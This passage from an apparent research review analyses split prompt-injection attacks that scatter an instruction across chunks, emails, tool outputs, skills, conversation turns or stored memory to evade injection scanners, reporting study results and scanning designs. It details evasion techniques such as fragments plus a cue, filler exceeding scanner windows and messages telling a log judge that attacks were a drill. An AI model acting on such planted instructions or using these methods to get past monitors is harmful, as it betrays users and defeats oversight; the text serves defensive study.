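An attack that gets past the scanner still has to work on the main model. Zhou and colleagues write that their prompts remain "fully actionable" for the main model, but they tested this much less than evasion. They measured evasion on about 900 to 1,500 prompts per scanner. For the main model, they report 200 checks of whether it recognised the intent and six example answers. They therefore give no attack success rate, and their figures of 100% refer only to evasion. Their introduction also overstates some of the scanner results. It puts evasion of the DeBERTa scanner at approximately 100%, although they measured 92.3%, and it names Llama Guard, which was not one of the four scanners they tested.

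In the recognition check, Gemini 3 Pro received the full text of prompts that had evaded a scanner. It recognised the malicious intent in all 200 cases, with placeholder filler and with passages from the novel. This is good evidence that a capable model can reassemble an instruction that no single chunk reveals. It does not show that the model would comply, because Zhou and colleagues counted a case as recognised if Gemini either restated the request coherently or refused it with a clear reference to its content. In the one full example they print, a request for ways to plant surveillance on company devices, Gemini refused, so the attack failed by the study's own definition of success.

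To show that models could carry out the instructions, the researchers used two with weak safety training, Dolphin 2.9.3 and a modified version of Qwen2.5-14B. They present six cases as representative and count a case as actionable if at least one model gave a cooperative or materially useful answer. The printed answers are uneven. Both models wrote the violent crime scene that one prompt asked for, and Qwen readily described a frightening simulation for another. In these two cases, the chunks had kept up to sixteen tokens together.

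The other four prompts had at most four interleaved tokens per chunk, and most of the answers were muddled. Qwen did give general steps for making a fake driver's licence as a film prop. But its reply to a prompt about Beethoven was a question about which historical figure the user meant. For a prompt requesting a story about self-prescribed antibiotics, Dolphin produced remarks on copyright law. In another case, Qwen described the text as fragmented and repetitive and offered a summary.

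In these examples, the models had the most trouble understanding the layout that evaded the scanners best. The two clearest successes came from the setting with Prompt Guard 2 22M and sixteen tokens together, where few prompts evaded the scanner. Six selected cases can't establish a rate, and Gemini's results suggest that a stronger model would have fewer problems with the fragments. *Overflip* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with Zhou's study, reports that of 92 prompts that passed Prompt Guard 2 86M with harmless padding, GPT-4.1 Mini complied with 28 and Llama 3.1 8B with 6.

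The attacker in Zhou's study is also the user, who types the whole prompt, can submit several versions and learns each time whether the scanner blocked it. Someone who plants text in a document usually gets no such feedback and also needs a lot of space. At four tokens per chunk, a 40-token instruction takes up ten chunks, or about 5,000 tokens. That would fit in a report or on a web page, but would be unlikely to fit in a calendar entry or a product review.

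The scanner results probably carry over to planted documents, at least for scanners that receive only the text and not its source. The main model's behaviour is harder to predict. Most of the six prompts requested content that a well-trained model might refuse to give anyone. Publishing a post on the company blog is an ordinary request, and the assistant has a reason to refuse it only if it detects that the instruction came from the document and not from the employee. Gemini's refusal of a surveillance request doesn't show that it would detect this. The assistant would also have the employee's actual request in its context, and might summarise the report and ignore the scattered words.

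## Can an agent act on an instruction scattered over documents and tool outputs?

In Zhou's experiments, one person typed the whole scattered prompt, and the scanner received it as a single text. But an agent gathers text from many sources, so an attacker who can write to two of them can put part of an instruction in each and rely on the agent to connect the parts.

### From malware to résumés

Payload splitting is older than language models. Malware authors use it to break a program into parts that don't individually trigger a virus scanner. Kang, Li and colleagues applied the idea to ChatGPT and related OpenAI models in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs* (2023). Their prompts gave names to several parts of a forbidden request, then asked the model to join the parts and respond to the result. At the time, OpenAI filtered both prompts and answers, and its models often refused malicious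 requests. These defences initially blocked only 12 of the 25 scenarios tested, and splitting got 11 of those 12 (92%) past all of them. OpenAI later patched many of the specific prompts, though modified versions still worked.

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023), a paper about a prompt-hacking competition, credits the technique to Kang and colleagues but also cites a 2022 source that had already called it a "Fragmentation Concatenation Attack".

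OpenAI's prompt filter received all the parts in one short text and still missed the request. Kang and colleagues compare such prompts to computer programs, whose behaviour can't in general be predicted without running them, and conclude that a filter is limited unless the model runs first. To be useful, though, a filter only has to join the parts in the cases that attackers use, and a small classifier trained on whole attacks may never have learned to do that.

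In these tests, the attacker was also the user. The best-known indirect version is a résumé example in the 2025 edition of the top ten security risks for language model applications, published by the non-profit OWASP (2024). An applicant puts pieces of an instruction in different parts of a résumé, and the model that evaluates the candidate combines them and recommends the applicant regardless of qualifications. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, traces the weakness to the step where the application joins texts or summarises them together. Prompt injection is still first in OWASP's newer edition, published in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

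*The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies indirect injections along nine dimensions, calls an attack "multi-payload" only if it needs complementary instructions or data from more than one planted text. If one text specifies the entire sequence, the instruction counts as a single payload, even when the agent needs many steps to carry it out.

### Why separate checks miss the connection

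Suppose one of the three 400-token supplier emails mentions that the company blog is due for a post, another contains a sentence about a security breach, and the third asks the reader to deal with anything left open in the other two. The scanner scores each email separately, so an email's score doesn't depend on what else the assistant has read.

A better classifier can't remove this limit. If the scanner passes each of the three emails when it arrives with harmless ones, it must also pass all three together. It can block the combination only by blocking at least one of the emails everywhere, including in inboxes where that email is harmless.

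*Runaway Reaction* (2026) formalizes this for agent skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. A checker labels each of two skills benign, and neither shows the harmful behaviour when run alone, but an agent that runs both carries out the attacker's task within its existing permissions.

Scanning the outputs in pairs would restore some connections, but twenty outputs make 190 pairs, and two of the supplier emails together no longer fit in a 512-token window. A pairwise scan could also miss an instruction split into three parts. *The Devil is in the Context* suggests that detection may require linking information across sources and keeping relevant context from earlier interactions, since the pieces may arrive at different times.

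The argument assumes that each piece looks harmless alone. In the example, the third email is the attacker's weak point because it tells the reader to do something. The largest experiment on fragmented injections against agents relied on a similar piece.

### Two fragments and a cue

*Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether agents would act on an instruction that they had to reconstruct. The agents worked with email, GitHub or Slack. In every environment, the researchers paired each of three ordinary tasks with nine attack objectives, which involved leaking data, damaging a reputation or deleting something. This made 27 pairs per environment and 81 per model. The attacker could write emails, repository content or chat messages that the agent might read, but couldn't change the user's task or the system's instructions.

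Each attack consisted of two fragments and a cue. A fragment gave part of the instruction, such as an action without its recipient. The cue told the agent to find the fragments, combine them and act on the result, but it could not name the action, target, tool or data. The researchers placed the fragments at separate points in a long stretch of filler, put the cue at the end, and adapted the attack to each model. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent's tool calls and the final state of the environment showed that it had achieved the objective.

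With 8,000 tokens of filler, the attack succeeded in 61.4% of cases, averaged over seven models. An attack adapted in the same way, but with the instruction stated whole and no filler, succeeded in 32.8%. Fragments with fixed wording succeeded in only 5.1%. The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Whole instruction | Fragments in one output | Fragments in separate outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
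| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

(Both fragment columns are for 8,000 tokens of filler.)

Fragmenting the instruction made the most difference for models that usually ignored the whole version. Qwen-3.6-27B went from 9.9% to 71.6%, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed. For GPT-4.1 and Ministral-3-14B, another adaptive method that kept the instruction whole worked better than fragmenting it, reaching 66.7% and 84.0% respectively. An attacker would have little reason to split an instruction for those two models unless it had to get past a scanner.

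The effect of splitting the instruction also varied by environment. It raised the attack's success rate from 15.9% to 55.0% in Slack, but only from 50.8% to 59.3% in GitHub. Under the fragmented attack, the agents still completed the user's original task in 49.4% of cases on average. An employee could therefore receive the requested summary and have no reason to suspect that the assistant had also done something else.

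The 61.4% is the share of cases for which Lee and colleagues found a version of the attack that worked, after adapting it to each model and objective before scoring. It applies to an attacker who can practise on a copy of the target agent. Someone with a single attempt at an unfamiliar agent should expect a lower success rate, and the 5.1% for fixed wording is probably a closer guide.

Neither the experimental set-up nor the appendix includes a scanner, and Lee and colleagues leave tests against stronger defences to future work. The study therefore measures reconstruction and does not test whether split payloads evade scanners.

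The layout would have been difficult for a scanner with a short window. If each fragment is equally likely to fall anywhere in the 8,000 tokens, a 512-token chunk could contain both fragments and the final cue only about 0.4% of the time, and a 2,048-token chunk about 7% of the time. But a scanner might still have flagged a single fragment. In the paper's example, the first fragment is a plain command to send a confidential report, with only the recipient missing, and many scanners might flag it.

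### What each piece contributes

To separate the effect of splitting from the effect of filler, Lee and colleagues tested all four combinations on the four models with the largest gains. They adapted the attack separately for each combination. The averages were:

| | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Two fragments and a cue | 0% | 75.3% |

The 75.3% is higher than the overall average because of how the researchers chose the models. The zero success rate without filler is harder to explain. The fragments then sit close together with a request to combine them, which is nearly the same as stating the instruction whole. Yet the fragments failed in all 324 cases, while a whole instruction worked in 29.3%. Perhaps a short text containing only fragments and a cue looks contrived, while the same cue at the end of a long document looks like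 part of the task. Lee and colleagues don't test this explanation or offer another, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

If it holds, shortening the text that an agent retrieves might make this attack less effective. The text would have to be quite short, though, because the average over all seven models was already 54.1% with 2,000 tokens of filler, the smallest nonzero amount tested. Doubling the filler from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens barely changed the average, which was 60.8%.

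In a second test, the researchers took attacks that had already succeeded and replaced some fragments with neutral filler of the same length, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. They ran each case three times. The cue alone never worked. The cue with one fragment worked in 0% to 29.3% of runs, depending on the model and environment, and the highest rates came from Gemma-4-31B with only the second fragment. Some fragments evidently contained enough of the instruction for the agent to guess the rest.

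This is fairly good news for scanning, because a scanner that catches and drops one fragment would stop most of these attacks. Part of the fall may be chance, since Lee and colleagues don't report how often the complete attacks worked when repeated. They also don't report a test with both fragments and no cue, which would be especially useful to a defender because the cue is probably the easiest piece to detect. Scanners are trained to look for instructions, and the cue has to read as one or the agent may treat it as more text to summarise.

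### Fragments in separate tool outputs

The main experiments put both fragments in the same retrieved text, which a scanner with a long enough window could have read in one pass. Lee and colleagues also placed the fragments in different tool outputs, so no scan of a single output would include both.

Average success was 40.7% with 8,000 tokens of filler in total and 47.6% with 16,000. The attack needed two additions in this layout. The first output contained a short primer that encouraged the agent to retain and combine related information, and each fragment appeared three times in its own output. The drop from 61.4% to 40.7% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of separating the fragments, and it might have been larger without the additions. They would also give a scanner more to detect, since the primer is a second piece of text that directs the agent.

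Separating the fragments had opposite effects on different models. The attack success rate fell from 71.6% to 3.7% against Qwen-3.6-27B but rose from 61.7% to 85.2% against Ministral-3-14B, and to 96.3% with the longer filler. Against GPT-5.6-Luna, the newest of the three OpenAI models, it was 0% with both amounts of filler. Attacks on that model had succeeded in 8.6% and 14.8% of cases when the fragments shared one output, so it was not immune to fragmentation, but it resisted every kind of attack in the study better than most of the other models.

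Those differences make it hard to predict how a model outside the study would behave. A more capable model should connect fragments more easily, but it may also be better at recognising that instructions in a tool output carry no authority.

### Refusing a request that has to be inferred

Three of Lee's co-authors had already studied how models respond to fragmented requests when no agent is involved. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 100 harmful requests from a standard test set, either whole or as two to four fragments. The fragments came alone or scattered through 16,000 or 64,000 tokens of text from books. A neutral question at the end asked the model to describe the procedure that the inserted facts implied.

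The researchers report a safety ratio, the share of answers that an automated judge did not rate as fulfilling the harmful request. For whole requests, the average was 100% without the books and 95% with 64,000 tokens of them. For fragmented requests, it was between 52% and 60% without the books, depending on how the fragments fitted together, and between 40% and 45% at the longest length.

The models could join the fragments. GPT-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, correctly reconstructed harmless requests split in the same way in 95% to 100% of cases. Yet with four fragments in 64,000 tokens, its safety ratio for harmful requests was 40%. At 16,000 tokens, it combined the fragments without recognising the result as harmful in 72.7% of its answers at the low reasoning setting and 13.0% at the high setting. More reasoning also helped the larger GPT-oss-120b, whose safety ratio at 64,000 tokens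 rose from 12% to 63%, but more than a third of its answers were still unsafe.

Splitting a request can therefore weaken the main model's refusals as well as the scanner. Zhou's study left open whether Gemini 3 Pro would carry out the scattered requests it recognised. Fu's tests bear on this, because the same model had a safety ratio of only 11% to 17% for fragmented requests at the longest length. However, Fu's fragments were meaningful phrases, which are much easier to follow than single words scattered among filler.

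Fixed fragments succeeded 5.1% of the time in Lee's agent tests, far below Fu's results, although Lee and colleagues took the method from Fu's work. In Fu's set-up, the user asks the model to combine the facts, whereas in the agent tests the request to combine the fragments comes from a document while the user asks for something else. The models, objectives and scoring also differ, but the gap suggests that diverting an agent from its task is harder than getting it to join two fragments.

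### Fragments in security logs

Some applications are meant to connect pieces from different records. Security teams, for example, use language models to summarise logs and investigate alerts. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) describes a common design that retrieves a batch of logs and places them all in the model's context. Attackers can insert text into the logs because their activity is recorded there. When a login fails, the log may include whatever username the visitor typed.

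In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were adversarial. The attacks' objectives included hiding an intruder's activity and extracting information. Without added defences, injections succeeded in 83.4% of cases on average. An attack called Context Stitching, which spreads the payload over several entries to evade filters that keep no memory of earlier entries, succeeded in 76.4%.

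The seven-point difference suggests that splitting makes the attack only slightly less effective in this setting. A likely reason is that an analyst wants the model to read many entries together and find links between them, so the user's task already encourages the behavior that Lee had to request with a cue.

A combination of input filtering, stricter prompts and checks on the output reduced attacks by 90.4% and left 8.4% succeeding. This figure covers all three defences together, so it doesn't show how much the input filter contributed. The output check doesn't depend on recognising the pieces of a split instruction, because it examines the model's answer, which comes after any reconstruction.

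A large batch of logs can also protect the main model by accident, because the surrounding text can hide an instruction from it as well as from a scanner. *The blind sentinel*, by the Emerging Evaluations Project, tested five open-source models. A whole injection worked in 60.4% of runs when it was among 10 logs, but in at most 1.2% in two conditions with 100 logs. The success rate of Lee's whole instructions fell by only four percentage points when the researchers added 8,000 tokens of filler, perhaps because they adapted the wording with the filler in place.

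### Skills that do harm only together

Checking agent skills separately can also miss harm that arises when they are used together, even if no skill contains any part of an attacker's instruction. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a backup skill that copies login credentials into an archive in a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public website, on the assumption that they contain only diagnostic data. Both skills have a legitimate purpose, but if a malicious web page gets the agent to run the backup skill and then the debugging skill, the credentials become public.

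Here the harmful capability is split across two skills, but the instruction on the web page could still be in one piece, so an injection scanner might catch it. A scanner that examines one skill at a time would miss the danger, which depends on a folder that the two skills happen to share.

Unlike Lee's study, *CompoSkill* (2026) tested scanners against the attack. It used three popular skill scanners and removed every skill they flagged. Checking skills separately helped, but between 50% and 65% of the harmful combinations survived. The strictest scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, halved the rate of harmful combinations from 63.2% to 31.6%. These scanners examine software packages, so the rates don't carry over to scanners that read emails and web pages.

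Attackers can also divide the harmful operations among skills. *CoRedSkill* (2026) tested workflows of three altered skills, replacing some of them with clean versions. The attack always succeeded with all three altered skills, succeeded in 36.6% of cases with two, and never succeeded with one. With two, the agent could sometimes work out the missing step from the remaining instructions and the context. As in Lee's removal test, removing one piece therefore stopped most attacks but not all.

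Skills are easier to check together than tool outputs. Gandhi and colleagues built a scanner that maps how installed skills share files and settings and call each other, then traces whether untrusted content or sensitive data can pass between them. On a benchmark of 1,325 skill sets, it found 99.6% of the risky ones, and 98.7% of the sets it flagged were risky. The scanner can run before the agent starts work, and many of the connections are visible in the code as file names or calls. Tool outputs arrive during the task, and two sentences in different emails may be connected only by their meaning.

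Such combinations also seem uncommon so far. Gandhi and colleagues found two dangerous combinations among 1,587 skills from popular public repositories, compared with 53 confirmed weaknesses within single skills.

### Passing the scanner and reaching the model

A split attack must meet two conditions. Every piece it needs has to pass the scanner, and the main model has to rebuild the whole instruction and act on it. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which all the pieces pass, multiplied by the share of those in which the model acts. If *k* pieces each pass with probability *q*, independently of one another, and the model acts on the complete set with probability *r*, the rate is:

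*q*<sup>*k*</sup> × *r*

If two fragments and a cue each pass the scanner 90% of the time, all three pass in about 73% of attempts. If the model then acts on them in 40.7% of those, as in Lee's test with separate outputs, the attack succeeds in about 30% of attempts. If the scanner lets only 20% of cues through, success falls to about 7%, even if it catches no more of the fragments. The pass rates are invented, but the example shows how much a scanner could gain by detecting just one kind of piece.

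Most changes that help a split instruction evade scanners make agents less likely to act on it, and vice versa. Zhou's scattered single words evaded the scanners but often confused the weaker models. Lee's fragments were whole phrases, which agents could use but a scanner might recognise. Dividing an instruction more finely also gives the scanner more pieces to catch. A more explicit cue makes the agent more likely to act but looks more like an injection, and repeating a fragment helps the agent notice it but gives the scanner another chance to detect it.

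Filler may be an exception, because in Lee's tests it both kept the fragments too far apart to fit in a short scanning window and made the agents far more likely to act on them. The log experiments in *The blind sentinel* had the opposite result, so an attacker can't rely on this.

Whether an agent acts on a scattered instruction also depends on the model, so the same pieces, with the same scanner results, can lead to a completed attack in one product and a refusal in another. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) tested a risky combination of skills on three of Anthropic's models. Haiku issued the whole chain of commands, Sonnet refused, and Opus 4.7 carried out only the download.

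Multiplying Zhou's evasion rates by Lee's success rates would not give a valid estimate of the danger, because the two studies used different fragments. Lee's fragments might have worked less well on the agents if they had been reworded to pass a scanner, and Zhou's scattered words might not have diverted an agent at all. An operator who wants a usable figure has to send the same split instructions through the scanner and then to the agent, and count how many pass and how many the agent carries out.

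## What changes when the pieces arrive over several conversation turns?

The main model usually receives the earlier turns again with every new message. A scanner receives only what the application sends it, so the developer has to decide how much of the conversation to include in each scan. Scanning only the newest message takes the least compute, but it can't combine pieces that arrived in different turns.

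### One instruction, three scanning scopes

Suppose the employee and the assistant work through a batch of supplier emails in a conversation of 20 turns, each adding 500 tokens. At turn 3, the assistant reads an email saying that "the sign-off" means the words "greetings from the penguins". An email at turn 9 mentions that the sign-off goes at the end of blog posts, and one at turn 15 asks for it on the next post. The complete instruction is harmless, but an attacker could split a harmful one in the same way.

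The application could scan the newest turn, a sliding window of recent turns or the full history:

| Scope | Turns scanned at turn 15 | Pieces in that scan | Tokens read over 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest turn | 15 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Last 5 turns | 11–15 | 1 | 45,000 |
| Last 13 turns | 3–15 | 3 | 91,000 |
| Full history | 1–15 | 3 | 105,000 |

A window that advances one turn at a time will at some point contain all the pieces if it holds at least as many turns as they span. Here it would have to hold 13 turns, which takes nearly as much computation as scanning everything. An attacker who is also the user can wait long enough between pieces that they never fit in the window together. Someone who plants emails can't control when the assistant reads them, so a shorter window would catch some of those attacks by luck.

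Scanning more of the conversation helps only if the scanner can read it in one pass. A 512-token scanner would have to split the history into chunks of about one turn each, so it would read ten times as much text and still never have two pieces in the same chunk. A 2,048-token scanner could read four turns at once.

Rescanning also repeats false alarms. If the scanner wrongly flags a phrase at turn 2 of a 20-turn conversation, that phrase appears in all 18 later scans of the full history, and the conversation may stay blocked until the application records that someone has cleared the phrase. If the scanner reads only the latest five turns, the phrase drops out after turn 6.

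Scanning only the newest turn works only if the scanner checked every earlier turn when it arrived. Some applications let the visitor's browser supply the history, so earlier turns may never have been scanned. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026) cites a finding by Kaya and colleagues that eight of 17 third-party chatbot plugins transmit histories without protecting their integrity. A visitor could forge earlier turns, which made injections three to eight times as successful. A scanner that checks only the newest message would miss the forged turns, so the application should keep the history on its own server or scan all of it.

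### The cost of rescanning, and ways to reduce it

For *n* turns of *m* tokens, scanning each turn once takes *m* × *n* tokens, while rescanning the full history at every turn takes:

*m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

If the scanner rereads the whole conversation at every turn, 20 turns of 500 tokens require it to process 105,000 tokens, 10.5 times as many as scanning each turn once. With 40 turns, it processes 20.5 times as many. The work in the attention step grows with the square of the input length, so over 20 turns it is about 144 times as much. At Azure's sample price, scanning the 20-turn conversation would cost about 16 cents instead of about 1.5 cents.

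Caching can remove much of this repeated work. A model that reads strictly from left to right can store its intermediate results for earlier turns and process only the new one, which cuts the 105,000 tokens to about 10,000. Each new token still has to be compared with all the stored ones, and storing the results takes memory. Scanners built on BERT-type models, such as ProtectAI v2, can't save work this way because they read in both directions, so a new message changes the results for every earlier token.

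Caching works only while the start of the text stays the same. A sliding window drops its oldest turn at each step, so its start keeps changing and the scanner has to process the whole window again. Scanning the full history can therefore take less processing than scanning a five-turn window.

With a running summary, the scanner doesn't have to keep the full text. If each turn is 500 tokens and each scan reads the new turn and a 300-token summary of the earlier ones, scanning 20 turns takes 15,700 tokens. A language model also has to rewrite the summary after each turn, which takes extra compute and time.

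The summariser has to select details before later turns show which ones matter. At turn 3, the meaning of "the sign-off" is a trivial detail that a good summary would leave out. If the summary omits it, the scanner's input at turn 15 includes a request to add a sign-off but not what the term means, while the main model still has the original email. The summary can also drop the source of a statement, so that a supplier's claim reads like a fact established earlier in the conversation.

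*An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) uses this method to detect scams. The system keeps a summary instead of a recent window because a scammer may make a promise early and exploit it much later. Of its 126 correct detections, 94 came from reasoning about the conversation rather than any single message. This supports looking beyond the newest message, but a scammer's promise is more obviously worth recording in a summary than the definition of a sign-off.

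### Dividing an instruction or disguising it

An attack can take many turns without splitting an instruction across them. *AgentLAB* (2026), a benchmark of long attacks on agents, includes attacks that chain harmless tool calls, gradually shift an agent's objective or plant a task in its memory. A planted task may arrive whole in one message, and a scanner could then catch it by reading only that message. A scanner needs to read several turns together only when no single turn contains enough evidence of the attack.

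MT-AgentRisk, the benchmark presented by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, contains both kinds. The researchers took 365 harmful tasks for agents that use a file system, a terminal, a web browser, a database or the note-taking service Notion. A language model rewrote each task as a sequence of two to seven turns, with an average of 3.19. The user is the attacker throughout, so the benchmark measures deliberate misuse and not indirect injection. A second model judged whether the agent completed the task:

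| Model | Success in one turn | Success over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.7% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 39.7% |
| Seed 1.6 | 63.3% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 55.1% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.2% | 84.9% |
| Average | 55.0% | 71.1% |

Only 30.4% of the sequences divide the task, so the 16-point rise doesn't measure the effect of splitting. The other 69.6% keep the task whole and hide it behind an extra layer. For example, one turn might give a destructive command an innocent name, and a later turn would run it under that name. A scanner that reads each turn separately could still catch the turn that contains the command.

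Some of the divided tasks also leave no pieces to reassemble, because the agent carries out one step after another until the harm is done. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) calls MT-AgentRisk a decomposition attack, but that description fits less than a third of it.

Dividing tasks didn't clearly work better than disguising them. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 69.4% of the divided tasks and 73.2% of the disguised ones succeeded, a difference within the margin of error. In a smaller test on the same model, inserting simple, unrelated tasks between the turns as filler also raised the success rate.

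### Memory that outlasts the session

Many assistants keep notes between sessions, but even a scanner that rereads the full history usually covers only the current session. Suppose an email in March defines "the sign-off", the assistant saves that definition, and another email asks for the sign-off in June. The scanner's history for June doesn't include the March email, but the main model receives the saved note.

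The note first arrived in an email, which the application would treat as untrusted. But many systems add stored memories to the system prompt, the part of the input that models trust most, as Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench*. A scanner that covers only user messages and tool outputs would not check the note when it returns there.

The researchers tested an attack called Trojan Hippo on a simulated email assistant. The attacker sends one email containing an instruction, which the assistant stores when it reads the inbox. After up to 100 harmless sessions, the user mentions a sensitive subject such as tax or health. The attack succeeds if the assistant then emails all the personal details in the user's message to the attacker.

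An automated search adapted the email to each subject and type of memory, and the researchers then measured success on new test cases, with 60 runs for each rate. They also tried limiting every stored entry to 80 characters. These were the success rates after 100 harmless sessions:

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | With 80-character limit | GPT-5-mini | With 80-character limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
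| List of saved notes | 85% | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| Facts extracted by a model | 80% | 20% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable past conversations | 85% | 30% | 80% | 15% |
| Past conversation kept in context | 100% | – | 60% | – |

Trojan Hippo persists in memory, but its whole payload arrives in one email, so a scanner has a fair chance of catching it on arrival. None of the four defences in the study was an injection scanner, so the rates don't show how often a scanner would catch it. Memory makes a miss more serious, because a single missed email can keep affecting later sessions.

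The 80-character limit gives some indirect evidence about divided instructions. It often split the payload into separate entries, and a search that finds the entry about tax may miss the one with the instruction on where to send the details. An attacker who divides an instruction across searchable memory therefore needs the search to return all the pieces together. The limit also made long, persuasive injections impossible, so the fall in success isn't due to fragmentation alone.

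A list of saved notes is easier for an attacker to exploit, because the assistant receives the entire list at every turn. The limit made no difference to Gemini in that setting. Das and colleagues attribute the attacks that still succeeded under the limit to payloads short enough to fit within it.

An application can reduce the gap by scanning entries when it stores them, then scanning retrieved entries again together with the new message. It can also track where text came from. One defence in the study labels everything the assistant stores after reading the inbox and blocks outgoing email in any session that retrieves a labelled entry. Das and colleagues observed no successful attacks under this policy, and it should work equally well against split instructions because it doesn't depend on wording. However, a session that reads the inbox can't send a reply without manual intervention, and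 with searchable memory, Gemini's average success on ordinary tasks fell from 99% to 71%.

### Evaluations of conversation-level scanners

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) has the most direct comparison of how much of the log a judge reads when attacks are spread over sessions. It uses 26 synthetic attacks and 28 harmless scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each scenario from one session at a time, from the full log, or from 50 entries selected by how surprising they were. Another model then rewrote the suspicious sessions, trying to get each one past the judge that read sessions separately.

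| What the judge read | Original attacks caught | Rewritten attacks caught | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| 50 selected entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

The judge caught all the original attacks from single sessions, which suggests they were not well hidden, though it also flagged 43% of the harmless scenarios. After the attacks were rewritten, it missed 12 of them from single sessions. Given the full log, it caught five of those 12 but missed six others that it had caught from single sessions, even though every log fitted easily in the model's context window.

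The selection did best after the rewriting, but the rewriting wasn't aimed at defeating it. Azarafrooz also warns that the samples are too small to rank the methods with confidence. On average, only the first 44% of the selection stayed the same from one scan to the next, so the judge would have to process more than half of it again each time. Slow-drip prompt injection is only one of the 26 attack categories, and many of the others are data theft or misuse by the user.

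A judge that reads the full log can also be a target. Some of the attacks end with a message telling the judge that the earlier sessions were an authorised drill. Others contain harmless-looking turns that form an instruction to the judge once the log joins them.

Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, isolated the effect of scope more cleanly by changing only how many user turns a detector read. The detector checks the main model's internal calculations for signs of danger, and the researchers combined its window scores with the max rule. They compared 537 jailbreaks, in which people tried over several turns to get forbidden content, with 2,000 real conversations. With Llama 3.1 8B and a false-positive rate of 10%, the detector caught 50.8% of the attacks when it read single turns, 40.0% when it read three-turn windows and 32.0% when it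 read the full history.

The order was different on Qwen2.5-7B, where the full history separated attacks from harmless conversations slightly better than any window, although every setting was close to guessing. Attacks that escalated through polite, neutral questions defeated the detector at every scope, partly because it read only the user's turns and the harmful text appeared in the model's answers. The threshold mattered even more than the scope. A threshold chosen on artificial conversations flagged 8.7% of those conversations but 90.9% of the real ones.

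Scanners also differ in whether they do better on a conversation as a single input or turn by turn. *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) reports F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that were correct. The paper's own detector scored 0.70 on conversations cut to 512 tokens and 0.66 turn by turn. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.19 on the cut conversations and 0.38 turn by turn.

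*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, 2026) describes a scanner that reads each turn once and carries forward a compact numerical summary of the conversation. It reached an F1 of 0.84 on multi-turn jailbreaks, compared with 0.67 for Prompt Guard 2, and added less than 20 milliseconds of delay on a modest graphics card. That would make it about as fast as small scanners that check one message. Prompt Guard 2 keeps no state between turns, but it is also a different model, so part of the gain may come from DeepContext's training.

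In a test on 100 MT-AgentRisk tasks, Li and colleagues compared two defences for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meta's LlamaFirewall, which includes Prompt Guard 2, reduced the attack success rate only from 88% to 85%. Using Claude itself to check the agent's whole course of action reduced it to 16%, but required an extra model call for every step. The second defence also used a much larger model and looked for policy violations, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from its wider view. Li and colleagues don't report how many harmless tasks this defence would have blocked.

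*Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) uses no language model, so it needs less compute. It matches each turn against suspicious phrases, then adds to the highest single-turn score according to how many turns match and how varied the matches are. It caught 90.8% of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2% of 10,066 harmless conversations. But those attacks were artificial conversations assembled from sentences with recognisable attack wording. It caught no attacks that escalated in innocent language, because turns that match no pattern add nothing to the score. It would miss the penguin instruction for the same reason.

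The harmless set also included 60 conversations with a single injection sentence among ordinary turns, and letting them through counted as correct. An operator would therefore need to run a per-message scanner alongside the method to catch such sentences.

Corll built artificial attacks because no public dataset of prompt injections over several turns existed. Most of the evaluations above use jailbreaks or harmful requests, where the user openly pursues the forbidden goal over several messages. None of them measures how often a conversation-level scanner catches an indirect injection split across turns. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* also says that no shared test measures detection, false alarms and added overhead under the same conditions for defences against false statements planted in earlier turns.

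A new dataset would have to keep detectors from recognizing attacks by cues such as position and length. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied detectors that read a model's internal state while an agent processes tool outputs. On the standard test, position in the conversation and text length were enough to separate most attacks from harmless cases. Adding matching harmless examples to the training data, including the same conversations without the injection, reduced false alarms on injection-free conversations from 41–80% to 4–27% across six models.

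## Does scanning the whole context at once work better?

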